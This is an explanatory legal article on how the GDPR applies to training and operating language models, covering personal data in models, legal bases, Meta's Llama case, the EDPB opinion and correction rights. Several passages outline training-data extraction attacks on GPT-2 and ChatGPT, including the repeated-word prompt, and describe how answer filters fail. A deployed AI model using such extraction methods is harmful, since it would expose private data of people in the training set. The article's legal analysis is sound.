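- Are legitimate interests enough as a legal basis for processing them?
- How does the required balancing work, and who checks it?
- Does unlawful training "infect" a model, to the detriment of those who use it?

The notes do not include Brink's own answers. He may have given them in the recording, but no later interview or article is known to contain them. In 2026 he published a book with the artist Florian Mehnert, *AI and the Future of Our Society* (the English title given by Härting's law firm). The firm's podcast notes do not give Brink and Mehnert's position on the GDPR. Brink and Härting also discussed a Munich copyright judgment against the music generator Suno, but the firm names only the topic. The answers below therefore come from authorities, courts and other lawyers.

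### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model contains personal data, every organisation that stores a copy is processing that data and needs a legal basis. People could then also request access to their data in the model itself, or its erasure. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR covers only the training, the prompts and the answers.

The Hamburg commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued in the July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The argument starts from how software cuts text into fragments before training. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Instead of the name, the model stores only numbers that make "ller" likely after "Mü" in some contexts and "he" likely in others, as in "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the commissioner's view, neither the fragments nor these numbers relate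 to a particular person. The EU's Court of Justice has treated coded strings such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those serve to point to a person or their property.

This argument is not conclusive, because what counts is whether someone can extract information about a person from the whole. The individual letters in a text file don't relate to anyone either. The commissioner replies that no key can restore all the training data the way a key restores an encrypted file. But the GDPR protects each person separately, so being able to recover one person's phone number would be enough.

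Researchers have recovered such data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out the passages to which the model gave unusually high probabilities and checked them against the training data. They found more than 600 memorised passages, including names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, some of which had appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, and for about $200 they collected more than 10,000 passages from its training data.

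The Hamburg commissioner knew of this research and answered that data count as personal only if someone can identify the person by means that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. The commissioner objected that the $200 figure leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately getting around a provider's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. The point about effort is fair when a researcher has to prove that a passage came from the training data, but it is weaker when someone only wants a phone number, because they can check it by dialing.

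Lawyers and industry also disagree about how often this happens. BVDW (2025), the German digital industry's association, calls the real probability vanishingly small and says almost all documented cases concern frequently repeated phrases or public figures. The passages from single documents found in GPT-2 are evidence against that, though GPT-2 is an old model. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) points out that most study results do not carry over from one model, or even one version of a model, to another.

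The EDPB's test allows for such differences. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, the EDPB held that information about a person can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and an insignificant risk of someone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

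The developer must supply the evidence, and passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. A model that only a company's employees can access may pass more easily than one that anyone can download. If the documentation does not convince the authority, the developer may already have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI would struggle to meet this standard, given what Nasr and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT.

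The opinion does not formally bind a court, and the debate has continued. In 2025 Germany's federal commissioner asked for views and evaluated 30 responses, more than half from business. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) report in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that two thirds of the responses favoured judging anonymity by the risk in each case. The rest were split evenly between "always anonymous" and "never anonymous". The risk of extraction was real or high according to 37% of responses and low according to 27%.

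According to Pesch, the Hamburg commissioner gave up the 2024 position at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025. Pesch relies on two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side. The official minutes record only that the commissioner made a statement.

### Whether legitimate interests are enough

The EDPB accepts that a developer can rely on legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB gives developing a chatbot as an example. The processing is not necessary if the developer could reach the same goal just as effectively by less intrusive means.

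To show that using personal data is necessary, OpenAI argues that a model needs personal information to learn language. This argument may justify leaving sentences about people in the training data, but it does not explain why the names and addresses have to be real. The EDPB suggests replacing them with invented ones, particularly for language models, where the content of the data often does not matter.

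Sensitive data are the bigger obstacle. The EDPB did not analyse Article 9, which bans processing such data unless an exception applies, but it cited a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice against Meta. Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as one block and cannot separate them at that point, the ban covers the whole block, even if only one item is sensitive. One exception covers data that people have clearly and deliberately made public themselves. A patient's own blog post might qualify, but a newspaper report about that patient would not. Taken literally, the judgment would make most large collections of web text unlawful.

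The Higher Regional Court of Cologne avoided that result in May 2025. Meta wanted to train its Llama models on adults' public profiles, and users could prevent this by objecting or making their profile private (Facultas, 2025). The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. According to Loschelder's *Darf Meta personenbezogene Daten für ihr KI-Training verwenden?* (2025), the court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis and saw no breach of the GDPR. Meta began training on 27 May, the day the court published its reasons. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers those reasons important guidance for any company that wants to train AI on customers' data.

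Meta had argued that it removed identifying details from selected data. The digital policy association D64 (2025) takes this as evidence that developers neglect stronger protection. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that operators may use sensitive data that users share about themselves, such as health details. For sensitive data about other people, the court followed case law on search engines and held that the ban on processing applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable".

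The judgment would not help OpenAI much with its early models. Meta announced the training beforehand, used data from its own services and let people object before it started. OpenAI had no contact with the people whose web text it used, and offered them an objection form only after the training. The EDPB counts both a direct relationship and an opt-out before training in a developer's favour. The Cologne court also decided in urgent proceedings, where judges examine the facts only briefly.

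### How the balancing works, and who checks it

The developer must do the balancing itself before it starts processing the data, and document the result. It considers the kind of data, the scale of the collection, the possible harm and what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it.

A developer can improve its position only with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include waiting between collecting data and using them, so that people have time to object, and excluding websites whose operators refuse automated collection. A developer could also erase data on request even when the law does not require it, or publish details of all its datasets. Brink, Schwartmann and Voss asked OpenAI for something close to this last measure in 2023, but the EDPB treats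 it as voluntary.

Supervisory authorities are supposed to check the result, and a court can do so if someone sues. In the Meta case, neither the authorities nor the court seems to have checked it thoroughly. According to Pesch, the Irish authority published a one-page press release the night before the Cologne hearing. In it, the authority said that Meta had made significant improvements but cited no provision of the GDPR. The two people Pesch interviewed recall the judges remarking that they would probably have to agree with the authority. The court noted in its judgment that the Irish authority had not "yet" prohibited the training, because it wanted to watch the consequences first.

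The Hamburg commissioner announced urgent measures against Meta at the hearing but dropped them after the judgment to keep the European approach consistent. A Dutch foundation then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, which dismissed the application in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough. If Pesch's account is right, the Cologne court relied on an authority that was still waiting, and the Hamburg commissioner then followed the court. Pesch still credits Meta with announcing the training and allowing objections, which gave users more control than its rivals did.

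### Whether unlawful training "infects" later use

For the HmbBfDI, this followed from its view of the model. An organisation that uses a model without personal data in it is not responsible for what the developer did during training. The EDPB agrees only where the model really is anonymous:

| Situation after unlawful training | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the developer uses it | The unlawful training counts against the developer in any new balancing and may make the use unlawful |
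| The model contains personal data and another organisation uses it | That organisation must make an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful; authorities take this into account |
| The model is anonymous | The training does not affect later use; prompts and other new personal data need their own legal basis |

The middle row matters most for the company that drafts an employee's reference with ChatGPT. The EDPB expects the company to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thoroughly it has to check depends on the risk its own use creates for the people in the training data. The company can no longer treat the Garante's finding on OpenAI's legal basis as established, because the Rome court annulled the decision.

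Authorities can also act against the developer directly. They can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If nothing milder works and the order is proportionate, they can make it erase the whole dataset or the model. Deleting a model would affect every organisation that depends on it, so such an order is hard to justify for a widely used chatbot. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether retraining would be enough.

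### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle several of these disputes by changing the law. A new Article 88c, which adds little to the EDPB's opinion, would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Developers would still have to weigh those interests against the interests and rights of the people whose data they use, and those people would get an unconditional right to object.

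The proposed exception for sensitive data would change more, because one sensitive item would no longer make a whole collection unlawful. Developers would still have to try not to collect such data and remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in but would have to keep it out of the model's answers.

The Commission also wants to define personal data more narrowly. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. A company running a model might then argue that the model contains no personal data for that company, although a skilled researcher could extract some.

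The German Bar Association (DAV) welcomes the attempt to create more legal certainty. The consumer federation vzbv wants the new definition struck out and insists on keeping to the existing case law. In July 2026, *Focus IT&C* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Oppenhoff, still described the data protection reforms as "announced".

### False statements about people

A lawful basis for training would not make ChatGPT's answers correct. In its May 2024 report, the EDPB's ChatGPT task force noted that OpenAI's training method can lead to biased or invented answers, which users are likely to take as fact. OpenAI must therefore warn users that a well-formed text "may be biased or made up", as GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the report. But the task force considered such measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according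 to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

The task force did not specify how accurate a chatbot has to be. A warning helps a user who would otherwise believe a false answer, but not the person the answer describes. Härting's objection that other AI applications also make mistakes addresses only part of the problem, because most of those mistakes do not attribute an invented crime or illness to a named person.

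It is also hard to measure how often this happens. In a submission to the federal consultation, Pesch (2025) writes that no method reliably detects invented statements. Such statements can concern people who do not appear in the training data, for example when a user types a colleague's name into the prompt. Removing personal data before training would not prevent these cases.

### Correcting or erasing one person's data

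Suppose a model keeps giving the wrong date of birth for Mia Müller. The model has no entry to correct, and the numbers that produce the date also help to produce answers about other people, other dates and German grammar, so changing them can make those answers worse. Researchers have developed methods that alter a single fact in a model, but these edits often fail when someone asks about the fact in another way, and many edits together can damage the model.

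A developer can delete the data from the training set and train the model again. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work for the federal commissioner, describe this as the really effective way to erase data, but also report the objection that it takes too many resources. Meta trained one version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion fragments of text, and no company will repeat that for each request. A company could collect requests and apply them to the next model, but people would have to wait for the erasure. Researchers are also testing "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of certain data after training. One respondent to the consultation compared this to deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse, because the model would still have learned the character from all the copies and references.

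Most providers therefore work on the answers. A filter checks a prompt or a finished answer and blocks it if it contains, for example, a certain name. Additional training can teach the model to decline such prompts. These measures work quickly, and 76% of the opinions in the consultation favoured handling people's rights at the level of answers. Bortnikov and Gosten describe these measures as "fighting symptoms", but also as the only practical option at present.

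A filter leaves the data in the model, so it offers no protection once people can download the model and run it without the filter. It can miss a person the user describes without naming, and it can block answers about everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, for instance, ChatGPT stopped when it was about to write "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely said was convicted of bribery. A provider can come closer to a correction by having the chatbot look up current information before it answers, though the model may still get the answer wrong.

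The right to correction in Article 16 requires more than stopping the chatbot from answering. The Garante had accepted erasure where correction was technically impossible, and the task force noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users. But the task force also wrote that a company cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a breach of the GDPR, because it has to build data protection into its systems from the start. The task force did not decide whether blocking an answer satisfies Article 16. According to the HmbBfDI, people can demand correction of the chatbot's output but not of the model, which would make the duty easier to fulfil.

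Two complaints by noyb could force a decision. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT had given wrong birth dates for its founder, Max Schrems, a case that CPO Magazine's *EDPB Report on ChatGPT* also describes. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it by blocking other information about Schrems. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons, along with true details about his family and home town. ChatGPT now searches the web for such questions and no longer repeats the story, but noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model. There is no known decision on either complaint.
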